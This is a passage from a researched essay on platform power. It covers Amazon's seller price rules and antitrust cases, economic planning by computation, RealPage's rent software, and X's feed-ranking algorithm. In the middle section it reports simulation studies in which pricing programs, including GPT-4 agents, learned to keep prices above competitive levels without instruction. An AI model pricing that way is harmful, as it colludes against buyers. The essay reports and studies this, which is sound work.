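The German decision is the most detailed on prices. On 5 February 2026, the Bundeskartellamt, Germany's competition authority, found that Amazon had abused its position, and it banned the three checks except in special cases such as extortionate prices. It objected partly because Amazon competes with the sellers whose prices it limited. It also ordered Amazon to give up €59 million, its estimate of what the company had gained. The order was meant to recover that gain, although Wolters Kluwer's *A Bee in the Bundeskartellamt’s Bonnet* calls it a fine. Schebitz (2026), in *BGH verhandelt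 über Preiskontrollen bei Amazon*, gives the date of the hearing at the Federal Court of Justice.

Amazon also has to tell German sellers what the remaining rule is, including how any price check works and how often the caps change. When it penalises a seller, it must tell her which product and price caused the penalty, what the threshold was and how long the penalty will last. She could then follow the rule or challenge it, much as she could with a published law.

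Italy's competition authority fined Amazon more than €1.1 billion in December 2021 for the way it linked Prime to its delivery service, though the authority reduced the fine after a later court ruling. The FTC makes a similar accusation, which Amazon has asked the judge to throw out (Riley, 2026, *Amazon Seeks To Nix 'Project Nessie' Claims From FTC Suit*). The same request covers the FTC's claim that Amazon used an algorithm to find products whose prices rivals would raise if Amazon raised its own.

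The judge had already dismissed part of the case, according to Retail TouchPoints' *Judge Partially Dismisses FTC Suit Claiming Amazon Illegally Maintains Monopoly Power*. The article also quotes Amazon's reply that the FTC "has it backwards". Amazon argues that it offers and highlights low prices, and that losing the case would force it to stop. This is a reasonable defence of a rule that favours the cheapest kettle on the page. It is less convincing when the rule penalises a seller because her kettle is cheaper somewhere else, though Amazon could say it doesn't want to promote a bad deal.

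The dispute depends on what sellers would charge in other shops if Amazon didn't compare prices. At a hearing on 4 December, economists for the two sides disagreed about the effects of Amazon's policies (Riley 2026, *Amazon Hearing Spotlights Economics Of FTC's Antitrust Suit*). The trial's start date is late March (Koenig 2026, *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials*), and the judge refused in October to postpone it (Koenig 2026, *Amazon Can't Push Back FTC Antitrust Trial*).

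California's case, which began in 2022, was due for trial on 19 January 2027, but a state judge has called that date unrealistic. In a ruling against Amazon, the court declined to decide a point before trial and did not find that Amazon broke the law, though the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Delivers Prime Victory Against Amazon* presents the ruling as a victory. PYMNTS's *Amazon Fails to Secure Early Victory in California Antitrust Case* reports that in April 2026 the court thought too many facts about the default offer were still in dispute.

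Better evidence may come from Japan, where Amazon has relaxed its price rule for sellers after a review by the competition authority (Seyfferth 2026, *Amazon Japan lockert die Preisregel für Verkäufer*). If other Japanese shops' prices for goods also sold on Amazon fall relative to prices for goods that Amazon doesn't sell, that would support the FTC's account.

The EU's Digital Markets Act also covers many of these practices. Under it, the largest platforms may not rank their own products above similar ones from other sellers, or stop businesses from offering lower prices elsewhere. The Bundeskartellamt relied instead on German law and on the EU's older ban on abusing a dominant position.

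### Is a marketplace like a government?

The legal scholar Frank Pasquale has argued that companies such as Amazon exercise "functional sovereignty", governing one activity wherever it takes place, whereas a state governs a territory. When Amazon settles a dispute between a buyer and a seller, for example, it does what a small-claims court might otherwise have done. The sociologist Vili Lehdonvirta also compares platforms with states in *Cloud Empires* (2022). People who trade with strangers online need someone to enforce agreements and punish cheats, and the companies that met this need came to govern the traders, who can't vote them out.

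Rolf and Schindler (2025), in *State Platform Capitalism*, likewise describe platforms as writing the rules of social and economic life, literally in their terms of service. They borrow the idea that platforms "enclose markets" by moving exchanges that used to happen between separate parties into a space with one owner.

The opposing view is that these are ordinary business terms. A shopping centre chooses its tenants, charges rent and fixes opening hours, and a supermarket decides which brands to put at eye level. Hardly anyone calls either sovereign, because a tenant can move and a brand can sell elsewhere. Online sellers have the same freedom, and many use it. Digital Commerce 360 gives the example of Huron, a men's grooming brand that sells both on Amazon and on its own website. Its co-founder says customers spend more per order on the website but visitors to Amazon are more likely to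 buy. He seems free to choose between the two.

Sellers who use several channels have less to lose if one of them treats them badly, but as long as they sell on Amazon, they are still subject to its rule about their prices. Suppose the kettle seller sells about 1,000 kettles a month on Amazon and 100 on her website. If she left Amazon and cut the website price to $30, she would get the same $24 for each kettle, but the website would need more than ten times as many customers to replace her Amazon sales. Amazon's site accounts for about 60 per cent of the turnover of German online trade in goods, according to the Bundeskartellamt, so many of those customers would be hard to reach elsewhere.

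The FTC quotes a seller who says that "we have nowhere else to go and Amazon knows it". This is one seller, chosen by the FTC, just as Huron is one brand that was doing well. Data on how much revenue sellers kept in the year after they left or lost their accounts would be more useful. If most kept nearly all of it, the comparison with a shopping centre would be fair.

Size alone doesn't make Amazon a government. It can't arrest sellers, and a state can overturn its rules, as Germany did. Bosoer concludes in *Between retreat and return* that the state shows no clear signs of retreat, even though governments now depend on technology companies for important infrastructure and some have opened diplomatic offices in Silicon Valley. Rolf and Schindler go further, arguing that the American and Chinese governments increasingly use their own countries' platforms to extend their power abroad.

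The comparison works best for Amazon's relationship with an individual seller. Amazon appears to have a good deal of despotic power, in Mann's sense, over small sellers. It amends the contract, and they can accept the change or leave. Sellers have more power as a group, since Amazon would lose most of its sales without them. But they would have to leave together to use that power, and each would gain customers by staying while the others left.

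### What does AI add?

Amazon could have written all of these rules without computers, but it could not have enforced them. If a person needed two minutes to check one product against the prices in other shops, checking five million products a day would take almost 21,000 full-time workers. According to the FTC, Amazon has estimated that it can detect a price change almost anywhere on the internet within hours for thousands of its most popular products. When monitoring takes so little labor, Amazon has less need for promises from sellers.

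Much of this takes only simple comparisons, such as checking whether $30 is less than $48. Machine learning helps more with judgements, such as whether a price is excessive when no other shop sells the same thing. Linklaters reports that Amazon uses it, among other methods, to calculate price limits that change over time. The Bundeskartellamt found that sellers could not tell what principles Amazon used to set the limits or roughly where they were. Like drivers who don't know the rating threshold, careful sellers therefore have to leave a margin for error, pricing well below the limit.

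AI agents that shop for people could weaken Amazon's control. The default offer is valuable because most people don't look any further, but an agent can compare every offer on the page in a moment. Suppose agents make 300 of the 1,000 kettle purchases each month and always choose the cheapest offer. A seller who has lost the default offer but has the lowest price on the page would sell just over 300 kettles a month instead of five. If agents also searched other websites, they would find her $30 kettle there, and she would have much less reason to charge $48.

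Advertising would lose value too. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose agent can log in to a customer's Amazon account and place orders. Amazon said that Comet entered customers' accounts covertly and created security risks, and that Perplexity had ignored requests to stop. Perplexity replied that agents "don't have eyeballs" for Amazon's advertisements. The Indian Express' *Amazon loses US court ban on Perplexity’s AI shopping tools* reports both arguments. Both may be right, because a company can have good security reasons for a rule that also protects its income.

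A federal judge banned Perplexity's agent from Amazon in March 2026, finding strong evidence that the company had broken a law against computer hacking. An earlier case seemed to support the ruling. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) explains that in 2016 an appeals court allowed Facebook to shut out Power Ventures, even though users had willingly given Power Ventures their Facebook passwords.

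On 4 August the same appeals court lifted the ban on Perplexity. The law applies to a person who accesses a computer without permission, and the court held that the person here was the customer, who was using the agent as a tool. The court rejected another request from Amazon on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

The ruling limits Amazon's power less than it might seem to. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, stresses that the court confined the ruling to this law and these facts, and the case continues. The court also noted that Amazon can still regulate access through its customer terms of service. If Amazon used those terms to forbid shopping agents, it would rule its buyers as it already rules its sellers, and a customer who disobeyed might lose her account.

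Even where agents are free to shop, their makers can influence how they weigh price against quality and delivery time when a shopper asks for a good kettle. The makers could also accept payments from sellers, as Amazon does for advertisements. A kettle seller would then have to please an agent maker such as Perplexity as well as Amazon, and a buyer who relied on the agent might never see the other offers.

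## Can AI direct prices and production across a whole economy?

Amazon can influence what a kettle costs in its own marketplace and sometimes beyond it, but it doesn't decide how many kettles the world makes or what steel costs. Directing a whole economy would require deciding both. Economists have argued since 1920 about whether anyone could do this, in the socialist calculation debate.

### The socialist calculation debate

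The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises opened the debate with *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920). He imagined a state that owns every mine, factory and machine. People could still trade the consumer goods it gave them, so a teetotaller who swapped his beer ration would help show officials what beer was worth. But the state would never sell a coal mine or a turbine, so these would have no prices. Officials who wanted more electricity could dam a river or extend a mine, and each project would use different amounts of steel, cement and machinery. Without prices for these, officials could not add them up and see which project was cheaper.

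The Polish economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s that a planning board could find the missing prices by trial and error. The managers of state firms would treat the board's prices as given, choose the cheapest method of production, and expand until making one more unit cost as much as it sold for. The board would raise the price of steel if it ran short and lower it if it piled up. The board would have come close to commanding diffused power, because it would set the price of steel without telling any factory how much to buy. By the 1960s Lange thought a computer could solve the equations for these prices in less than a second, although he still wanted shops to sell consumer goods in the ordinary way.

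Friedrich Hayek, another Austrian economist, objected that Lange's managers could cheat, and that checking their figures would take an enormous bureaucracy. His more basic objection, in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), was that no one has all the facts a planner would need. If a tin mine closes or someone finds a new use for tin, the price of tin rises, so buyers use less or switch to substitutes, whose prices then rise too. Tens of thousands of people adjust "without an order being issued", and hardly any of them know the cause. To get the same result, a planner would have to know each user's circumstances, and many of these, such as a ship about to sail half empty, never reach any statistical office.

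### Planning as a mathematical problem

The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich showed how to treat planning as linear programming, which means finding the largest value of a weighted sum within fixed limits. Suppose a factory has 100 kg of cotton and 80 machine hours. A sheet takes 2 kg of cotton and one hour, and a towel takes 1 kg and one hour. The planner values a sheet at 3 points and a towel at 2. If the factory makes *x* sheets and *y* towels, the problem is to maximise

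3*x* + 2*y*

without exceeding either limit:

2*x* + *y* ≤ 100 (cotton)

*x* + *y* ≤ 80 (machine hours)

The best plan is 20 sheets and 60 towels, worth 180 points. With one more kilogram of cotton, the factory could make 21 sheets and 59 towels, worth 181, so the extra kilogram is worth one point to the planner. Economists call this value a shadow price. This partly answers Mises's objection, because the calculation puts a price on cotton even though nobody sells it. A plan for a whole economy has the same form, with a quantity to choose for every product and a limit on every resource.

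### How long would the calculation take?

The statistician Cosma Shalizi estimated this in *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (2012). For the best general methods he knew of, the number of steps needed to solve a linear programme is at most proportional to

(*m* + *n*)¹·⁵ × *n*² × log(1/*ε*)

where *n* is the number of quantities to choose, *m* is the number of limits and *ε* is the error the planner will accept. If the limits increase in step with the quantities, the work grows with the 3.5th power of *n*. Doubling the number of goods then multiplies the work by about 11 (2³·⁵).

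The Soviet Union had about 12 million distinct products in 1983, according to the economist Alec Nove. Shalizi generously assumed that a computer could plan for 12 million goods in one second. But a coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan has to treat the same coat in two places as two goods. With 1,000 places, there are 12 billion goods, and the calculation would take about a thousand years.

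The exponent of 3.5 is correct for those methods, but *Solving Linear Programs in the Current Matrix Multiplication Time* (Cohen, Lee and Song, 2018) presents a method whose work grows with roughly the 2.37th power of the number of goods. The table compares the two with the ideal case, in which the work grows in proportion to the number of goods.

| Exponent | Twice the goods | 1,000 times the goods | Time, if 12 million goods take a second |
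|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | 11 times the work | 32 billion times the work | 1,000 years |
| 2.37 | 5 times the work | 13 million times the work | 5 months |
| 1 | 2 times the work | 1,000 times the work | 17 minutes |

The last column assumes that the new method also starts at one second, which nobody has shown. The formulas describe only how work grows, so they can't tell us how long a particular problem takes.

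Because the work grows with the number of goods raised to the power of 3.5, a computer 1,000 times faster can plan for only about seven times as many goods in the same time. Shalizi also thought that a rougher plan would hardly help, because the work in his formula depends only on the logarithm of the error. Allowing an error of one part in a hundred instead of one in a million would cut the work by just two-thirds.

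This was too pessimistic, because other methods gain much more from approximation. *PDLP* (2025) describes one that Google has made available, which takes many simple steps and avoids the most computationally demanding operations of the older methods. It found approximate solutions to several problems that conventional software struggled with. Deza, Dey and Van Hentenryck (2026), in *Distributed Linear Programming on GPU Clusters at Extreme Scale*, ran a similar method on 76 graphics processors, the type of chip that runs most AI. They solved a problem with 13.6 billion quantities in about 32 minutes. Shalizi had estimated a thousand years for a problem with fewer quantities.

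Their problem was much easier than a national plan, though. They generated it artificially, and each quantity appeared in only three limits on average. It had only about two million limits, whereas a plan for 12 billion goods would need roughly one for each good in each place. Of the 11 standard test problems they tried, the one they failed to solve had just 32 million quantities, so a problem's structure can matter more than its size.

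Real production also isn't linear. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much empty as full, and a steel mill requires a large investment before it makes any steel. No general method can reliably find the best plan when there are many such fixed costs. Still, a planner rarely needs the best plan, and the difficulty of computation is a much weaker objection to planning than it was in 2012. Better algorithms and chips account for most of that change, and AI for little of it.

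### Would the planner know the truth?

A perfect calculation gives a bad plan if the figures are false. Suppose the textile factory's manager reports 60 machine hours instead of 80, so that he can meet his target easily. The best plan is then 40 sheets and 20 towels, worth 160 points, when the true hours would have allowed 180. The factory fulfils the plan while its machines stand idle for 20 hours. Shalizi thinks mathematics has no good remedy for such lies. The Soviet state tightly controlled its provincial officials, but its factory managers still had reasons to understate what they could produce.

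The historian Yuval Noah Harari is the best-known advocate of the view that AI favours centralized systems. In *Why Technology Favors Tyranny* (2018), he argues that AI can process enormous amounts of information in one place and that machine learning improves with more data, so AI might "make centralized systems far more efficient than diffuse systems" (quoted in Democracy Digest).

AI does weaken Hayek's objection for facts that could be recorded but previously weren't. A shipping company can now track the free space on every vessel, and a meter on the textile factory's machines would expose the manager's lie. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) add that AI can capture skills and local knowledge that people previously held only in their heads. If headquarters can obtain what a branch manager knows and has the AI capacity to use it, it no longer has to leave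 the decision to her. They predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less freedom for local managers, and find early evidence largely consistent with this. Hitzig was affiliated with OpenAI when she presented the work. Goldfarb, in a published discussion of the chapter, *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, agrees that such centralisation is a possibility worth highlighting.

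Larger firms are a long way from a planned economy, however. A hotel chain that takes pricing away from its local managers still buys beds and hires cleaners at prices it doesn't set. Headquarters can use those prices to judge whether its own plans are wasteful.

The economist Daron Acemoglu (2023) gave a more sceptical answer before either of those papers. He took Hayek to imply that not even an all-powerful language model could handle dispersed knowledge, because some of it can't enter statistics. But he warned in the same article that markets might not keep information decentralised either, since a few very large companies are developing AI.

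Some knowledge doesn't exist until people have to choose. A family may not know how much it would give up for a bigger flat until it sees the rent. Past purchases can help a model predict this, but they are much less useful for products that nobody has sold yet. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which supports planning, treats computation as a settled question but accepts that the objection about knowledge is "still very valid".

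Simulations can't yet show whether AI could direct prices and production across a whole economy. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, compared a simulated planner with a simulated market in artificial economies of 150 sectors. On a scale that combined unmet demand, inequality, corruption and other harms, the planner's average loss was 0.10 and the market's was 0.31. But only the planner could use the table showing which sectors supply which, and in a typical run 41 per cent of sectors had no firms. Fernández Salguero acknowledges both flaws and claims only to have tested the software.

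### What should the plan aim for?

In the textile example, the planner valued a towel at 2 points. If it were worth 1 point, the best plan would be 50 sheets and no towels. Somebody has to choose such values for every good in every place. Shalizi argues that no person could have real preferences about billions of goods, so a dictator is no better off than a committee. Citizens could vote on a summary of the plan, but officials would then fill in the details, which also favour some people over others.

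A language model could fill them in faster. It could also ask millions of people what they want, which no planning office could do before. But people want different things, and the model's developer or operator would have to decide how to weigh a pensioner's heating against a student's train fare. AI doesn't weaken this obstacle much, and it could make the choice harder to notice by making it look like a technical result. Markets also weigh people's wants, giving more weight to people with more money.

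A firm avoids much of this difficulty because it can aim for profit. It also needs far less information than a national planner if it only wants to set prices in one market. Individual markets are where software has come closest to directing the prices of firms that are supposed to compete.

### Shared pricing software

RealPage sells software that recommends rents to landlords. In August 2024, the US Justice Department and eight states sued the company, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data on the rents tenants actually paid, which it used to recommend a rent for each flat. In January 2025, the department added six large landlords to the case, which together ran more than 1.3 million flats.

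Landlords can earn more by raising rents together. Suppose a landlord lets 97 of her 100 flats at $1,500 a month, earning $145,500. If she raises the rent to $1,575 and her rivals don't, she might let only 85 and earn $133,875. If her rivals raise theirs too, tenants have nowhere cheaper to go, so she might let 95 and earn $149,625. Software that advises all of them can make the second outcome more likely, even if the landlords never speak to one another.

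RealPage denied wrongdoing and said landlords were free to reject its recommendations. In November 2025 it agreed to a proposed settlement with the Justice Department, without a fine or an admission of guilt. The terms bar the software from using competitors' private data to set current rents, and RealPage may train its models on such data only if it is at least a year old. They also require a court-appointed monitor. In a separate case brought by tenants, Greystar, the largest American landlord, and more than 20 other companies agreed to pay over $141 million in total.

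The case ended without a trial, so no court decided how much the software raised rents. But tenants were in much the same position as people facing Hayek's tin price, except that part of the figure they saw came from one company. It looked like the market rent, and they adjusted by paying it, moving or sharing a flat.

### Programs that learn not to compete

Sellers may not even need to share software. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tested this by simulating two sellers, each with its own program that began with no knowledge of the market. In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices, then received data on its profit and the other seller's price. Over many rounds, it came to favour the prices that had earned more profit. The programs could not communicate, and nobody told them to cooperate.

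The programs usually settled on prices that earned 70 to 90 per cent of the extra profit a monopoly would make. If two sellers would make $100 a day under competition and $150 as a monopoly, the programs would make $135 to $145. When the researchers forced one program to undercut the other, the other responded by cutting its price, and both returned to high prices within a few rounds. With four sellers, the programs still gained a little over half the extra profit. But learning this took hundreds of thousands of rounds, far longer than a shop could spend experimenting.

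Language models need no such training. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had agents based on OpenAI's GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds in a similar simulated market. Each agent received past prices and sales, its own earlier notes, and instructions in ordinary English to maximise long-run profit. The agents' prices stayed above the competitive level, but were lower when the instructions mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually sells more. Their notes often referred to avoiding a price war.

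Both experiments used simple markets that no new seller could enter, so they show that such pricing is possible but not that it is common. Each seller set up a program to earn money, and the high price resulted from how the programs reacted to one another, without anyone choosing it. This is closer to diffused power than to command. It would be more like command if one company wrote the standing instructions for thousands of competing shops, because the company could then move their prices by changing a sentence. The company might still struggle to predict how far prices would move, since small changes in wording had effects that nobody had asked for.

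So far, companies can steer the prices of existing goods where sellers share software or a marketplace, which can affect millions of homes or a large part of a country's online trade. They have much less control over production. Software can recommend a rent of $1,575, but it can't stop a builder who doesn't use it from putting up cheaper flats nearby. To control construction as well, the software's owner would need power over land, cement, bank loans and planning permission, and would have to decide how many flats a city should have.

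## What happens when an owner changes a recommendation algorithm?

The owner of a social media feed has an easier task than the owner of a rent-setting program, who can't control what builders do. Users write the posts for free, and a recommendation algorithm chooses which ones each user sees and in what order. If anyone can command the spread of opinions and tastes, it seems likely to be the owner of a feed.

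An owner can influence people by changing a recommendation algorithm only if someone orders the change, the change alters what people see, and what they see alters what they believe or do. People often treat evidence of one step as evidence of another. A leaked message to engineers can prove that someone gave an order, but not that the order changed anyone's opinion. Opinions measured in a survey can also change without anyone intending it.

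### How a feed ranks posts

X (Twitter until July 2023) has published much of its ranking code. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, traced how it works. When a user opens the "For You" feed, the software gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and some from strangers. It drops posts older than 48 hours and those the user has already seen. A model then predicts how likely this user is to react to each remaining post in any of 15 ways, such as liking or replying. The software multiplies each probability by a weight and adds the results:

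score = (weight of a like × chance of a like) + (weight of a reply × chance of a reply) + …

Suppose either of two posts could appear at the top of a user's feed. One is a photo of a bridge, which the user has a 10 per cent chance of liking and a 0.5 per cent chance of replying to. The other is an angry post about immigration, with a 4 per cent chance of a like and a 2 per cent chance of a reply. A like has a weight of 1, and other reactions don't count.

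| Weight of a reply | Score of the photo | Score of the angry post | Shown first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.115 | 0.10 | Photo |
| 27 | 0.235 | 0.58 | Angry post |

The order reverses once a reply counts for more than four likes. The higher weight is realistic, since Solomon Messing, a former Twitter employee, found it in documentation that accompanied the company's code in 2023. Such a change can put more angry posts in front of people even if nobody at the company has an opinion about immigration.

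Final rules then raise or lower the scores of particular posts. By default, a reply from a stranger keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56 per cent, of its score. In 2023 the code also favoured people who paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying their posts' scores by four for followers and by two for everyone else. If the photographer in the example had paid, the photo would score 0.94 for followers and return to the top, whatever weight replies had in the angry post's score. Bekavac and Mayer found that these boosts no longer run in the 2025 version, although the model still receives the author's checkmark as an input.

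### Orders at X, Meta and TikTok

The best-documented order to change a recommendation algorithm came from Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter in October 2022. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system* describes what happened after the Super Bowl in February 2023, when a post by Musk got about 9 million views and a similar one by President Biden got nearly 29 million. At 2:36 the next morning, Musk's cousin James asked the company's engineers for urgent help. Musk's deputies had told them they would lose their jobs if his figures didn't improve, and about 80 people worked on the problem. By the afternoon, the software exempted Musk's posts from its filters and multiplied their scores by 1,000. In the example, that multiplier would lift a post scoring 0.001 above both the photo and the angry post. Users opened the app and found a dozen or more of his posts.

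Platformer relied on unnamed insiders and internal documents. Mollman (2023), in *Elon Musk says Twitter will sue a ‘disgruntled employee’*, reports that Musk called the article "bogus" and said Twitter would sue the employee he blamed for it. But Musk had also posted a picture of a woman labelled "Elon's tweets" forcing milk on another labelled "Twitter", and had promised "adjustments" to the algorithm. Platformer reported that a smaller boost remained afterwards.

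Independent data from the same weeks are consistent with the report. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues, 2025) used feeds that 806 Americans had shared with other researchers between 11 and 27 February 2023. In a politically balanced group of 376 users, Musk appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 and the algorithmic feeds of 179. For Biden's official account, the figures were 74 and 68. Musk was the most followed account in the sample, so some of his gain may reflect popularity, but the algorithm increased his reach much more than any other account's.

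This was a clear case of authoritative power inside the company, because engineers obeyed a definite order under threat of dismissal. Users received no order, and most could not have known why they were suddenly seeing so much of Musk if journalists hadn't found out.

Meta, which owns Facebook, Instagram and Threads, has announced its changes. It began to reduce political posts in Facebook's feed in 2021, and in February 2024 it said that Instagram and Threads would stop recommending political posts from accounts that users didn't follow. In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump's second inauguration, its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced that political content would return. The timing suggests that he was adapting to a new government, and that an owner who controls an algorithm may still adjust it to suit someone more powerful.

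Control of TikTok's American service changed hands without any known order about content. A 2024 US law required TikTok's Chinese parent company, ByteDance, to give up control of the service. In January 2026 a joint venture took over, in which the software company Oracle and the investment firms Silver Lake and MGX hold 15 per cent each and ByteDance keeps just under 20. The venture's tasks include retraining the algorithm on American users' data. Within days, users complained that posts critical of the government were getting no views, and the company blamed a power failure at a data centre. Users could not tell from a post's view count whether it had been suppressed or affected by a fault. TikTok's staff could already promote videos by hand, a practice the company acknowledged in 2023 and calls "heating", so the new owners acquired a way to order the promotion of particular videos as well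 as an algorithm.

### What a break in the figures can prove

Without a leak or an announcement, researchers have to look for signs of an owner's order in publicly available data. Graham and Andrejevic (2024), two Australian media researchers, studied engagement with Musk's posts between January and October 2024. They added up how far each figure lay above or below the average and looked for the date when the running total turned sharply. This was around 13 July, the day Musk endorsed Trump for president. They then compared the growth in Musk's engagement after that date with that of other prominent political accounts.

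| | Musk | Other accounts | Musk's growth relative to theirs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Views per post | +138% | +57% | 1.5 times |
| Reposts | +238% | +152% | 1.3 times |
| Likes | +186% | +130% | 1.2 times |

The last column divides Musk's growth by the others' growth, which for views is 2.38 / 1.57, or about 1.5. His advantage was largest in views, which the feed controls most directly. One would expect this if someone had raised his multiplier, but it would also happen if curious people looked at his posts without liking them.

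Users may have been curious about Musk's posts because a gunman tried to kill Trump on the same day, which is why Musk endorsed him. Pixel Envy's *Potential Algorithmic Bias on X During the 2024 U.S. Election*, a blog post about the study, points out that Graham and Andrejevic left the assassination attempt out of their working paper, although they mention it in their summary for general readers. Suppose the news made people twice as likely to react to Musk's posts. The model would learn this from their behaviour, so its predicted probabilities and the scores would both double. If an engineer had instead doubled Musk's multiplier, the scores would have been exactly the same. Nobody outside the company could tell from view counts which had happened.

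Comparing Musk with other accounts removes the effect of the news only if the news would have helped all of them equally. This is unlikely, because Musk was part of the news. The comparison between parties is even weaker. It covers only five accounts on each side, and Pixel Envy notes that the Democrats were politicians while the Republicans were commentators and Trump's eldest son. Iyer (2024) reports in *New Research Points to Possible Algorithmic Bias on X* that the Republican accounts gained more views after July but that reposts showed no significant difference between the parties. Graham and Andrejevic accept that they can't know the cause without access to the company's systems.

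The published code could not settle the question either. X had not updated it between July 2023 and the time of the study. The later version that Bekavac and Mayer examined contains 30 ranking weights, all set to zero, because the real values are stored elsewhere and X can change them at any time. They list 13 components that the running system needs but the release omits, including the ranking model. The code therefore shows which settings can be changed, but not when anyone changed them.

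### Audits of the feed

An audit can at least remove the influence of the news by comparing a user's algorithmic feed with a feed of only the accounts they follow, on the same day. *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale* (2026) did this on X and found more toxic, polarising and political posts in the algorithmic feed. Left-leaning users saw over 22 per cent more right-leaning content there, while right-leaning users saw 17 per cent less left-leaning content. Left-leaning users didn't see significantly more or less content from their own side. If the algorithm had only been showing people what they agreed with, each group would have seen more content from its own side.

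This tilt began before Musk bought Twitter. The company's own researchers had already published an experiment in which they randomly gave some two million users a chronological feed and found that the algorithm favoured right-leaning politicians and news sources. *The Role of Follow Networks and Twitter's Content Recommender on Partisan Skew* (2025), an outside audit of the feed during the 2022 US midterm elections, supports their finding.

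Efstratiou and colleagues offer an explanation that doesn't depend on an order from the owner. In their data from February 2023, right-leaning accounts gained exposure in the algorithmic feed, but this advantage disappeared once the researchers adjusted for how often an account posted agitating content, whether it had an official checkmark, and whether Musk had replied to it or reposted it. Right-leaning accounts posted more agitating content, and Musk interacted with 99 of them, when about 48 would be expected by chance. Each account he interacted with reached about four more users per thousand in the algorithmic feed. Left-leaning accounts still lost exposure after these adjustments, so the explanation is incomplete. *Political Biases on X before the 2025 German Federal Election* (2025), an audit with two test accounts, likewise suggests that politicians of the far-right AfD and the far-left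 BSW may do well because their posts attract more likes and reposts.

These findings weaken but don't refute the claim that someone at X ordered a political tilt. An owner could help one party without naming it in the code, by giving more weight to replies if he knew that its supporters post more things that people argue about. Adjusting for agitating content would then remove the effect of his favouritism from the results.

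### Did anyone change their mind?

Three large experiments have tested whether the ranking of a feed affects political views, and they seem to disagree.

| Experiment | What the researchers changed | Users | Length | Main effect on views |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook and Instagram, 2020 | Chronological feed instead of the algorithm | About 23,000 and 21,000 | 3 months | None detected |
| X, 2023 | Algorithm on or off | 4,965 | 7 weeks | More conservative after switching on, no change after switching off |
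| X, 2024 | Hostile political posts moved down or up | 1,256 | 1 week, after 3 days without changes | About 2 points out of 100 warmer or colder towards the other party |

The political scientist Andrew Guess and colleagues ran an experiment on Facebook and Instagram in cooperation with Meta during the 2020 US election, and published it in 2023. Users who received a chronological feed spent much less time on the platforms, and saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources. But their political attitudes, knowledge and hostility towards the other party did not change detectably.

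Chhandak Bagchi and colleagues objected in 2024 that Meta had introduced emergency measures around the election to reduce unreliable news in its ordinary feed. The users who kept the algorithm, Guess and colleagues' comparison group, were therefore using an unusually cautious version of it. The comparison is still valid because users were assigned to feeds at random, but the result may not hold for the algorithm Meta uses in a normal month. Studying an algorithm's effects is harder if its owner can change it halfway through.

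*The political effects of X’s feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment run without the company's involvement. In the summer of 2023, the researchers paid American users to stay on either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, chosen at random. About a quarter of the participants had been using the chronological feed. Among them, those who switched to the algorithm moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction on an index of policy questions and current events. About 25 per cent of them called the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, compared with 20 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. They were also 7 percentage points less likely to have a positive view of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky.

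Participants who switched the other way, from the algorithm to the chronological feed, didn't change their views. This part of the experiment had three times as many people, so a shift of 0.12 in the liberal direction would have been easy to detect.

*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment in which a browser extension intercepted each participant's X feed. A language model scored every political post on eight attitudes, such as hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved posts that expressed at least four of them up or down the feed. An earlier version, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes and Partisan Animosity* (2024), gives the results in detail. People who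 saw about 91 per cent less of this material felt 2.1 degrees warmer towards the other party on a scale from 0 to 100, and people who saw 23 per cent more felt 2.5 degrees colder. American partisans had taken about three years to cool by that much. The estimate of warming is very uncertain, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere between 0.2 and 4.1 degrees. The posts also affected how angry and sad people felt while scrolling, but not how they remembered feeling over the week.

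### Why the experiments disagree

Much of the disagreement disappears once we separate turning an algorithm on from turning it off. Facebook's users had already had its algorithm for years, so Guess and colleagues could only test the effect of turning it off. Gauthier and colleagues also found no effect on opinions from turning an algorithm off.

The researchers attribute the difference to the accounts people follow while the algorithm is on. Those who switched to it became more likely to follow conservative accounts, especially political activists, and they kept following them afterwards. A chronological feed shows whatever a person's chosen accounts post, so the algorithm's past suggestions stay in it. The chronological feeds of people whom the experiment had moved to the algorithm contained 60 per cent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never left the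 chronological setting. This also helps to explain how the algorithm could matter even though it directly raised the share of conservative posts only from about 15 to 17 per cent.

The explanation isn't certain. People who had chosen the chronological feed were older and better educated than the others. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for these differences, but people who chose that feed may also care more about controlling what they see, and so could react differently to an algorithm. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how the other three-quarters of users responded when they first joined.

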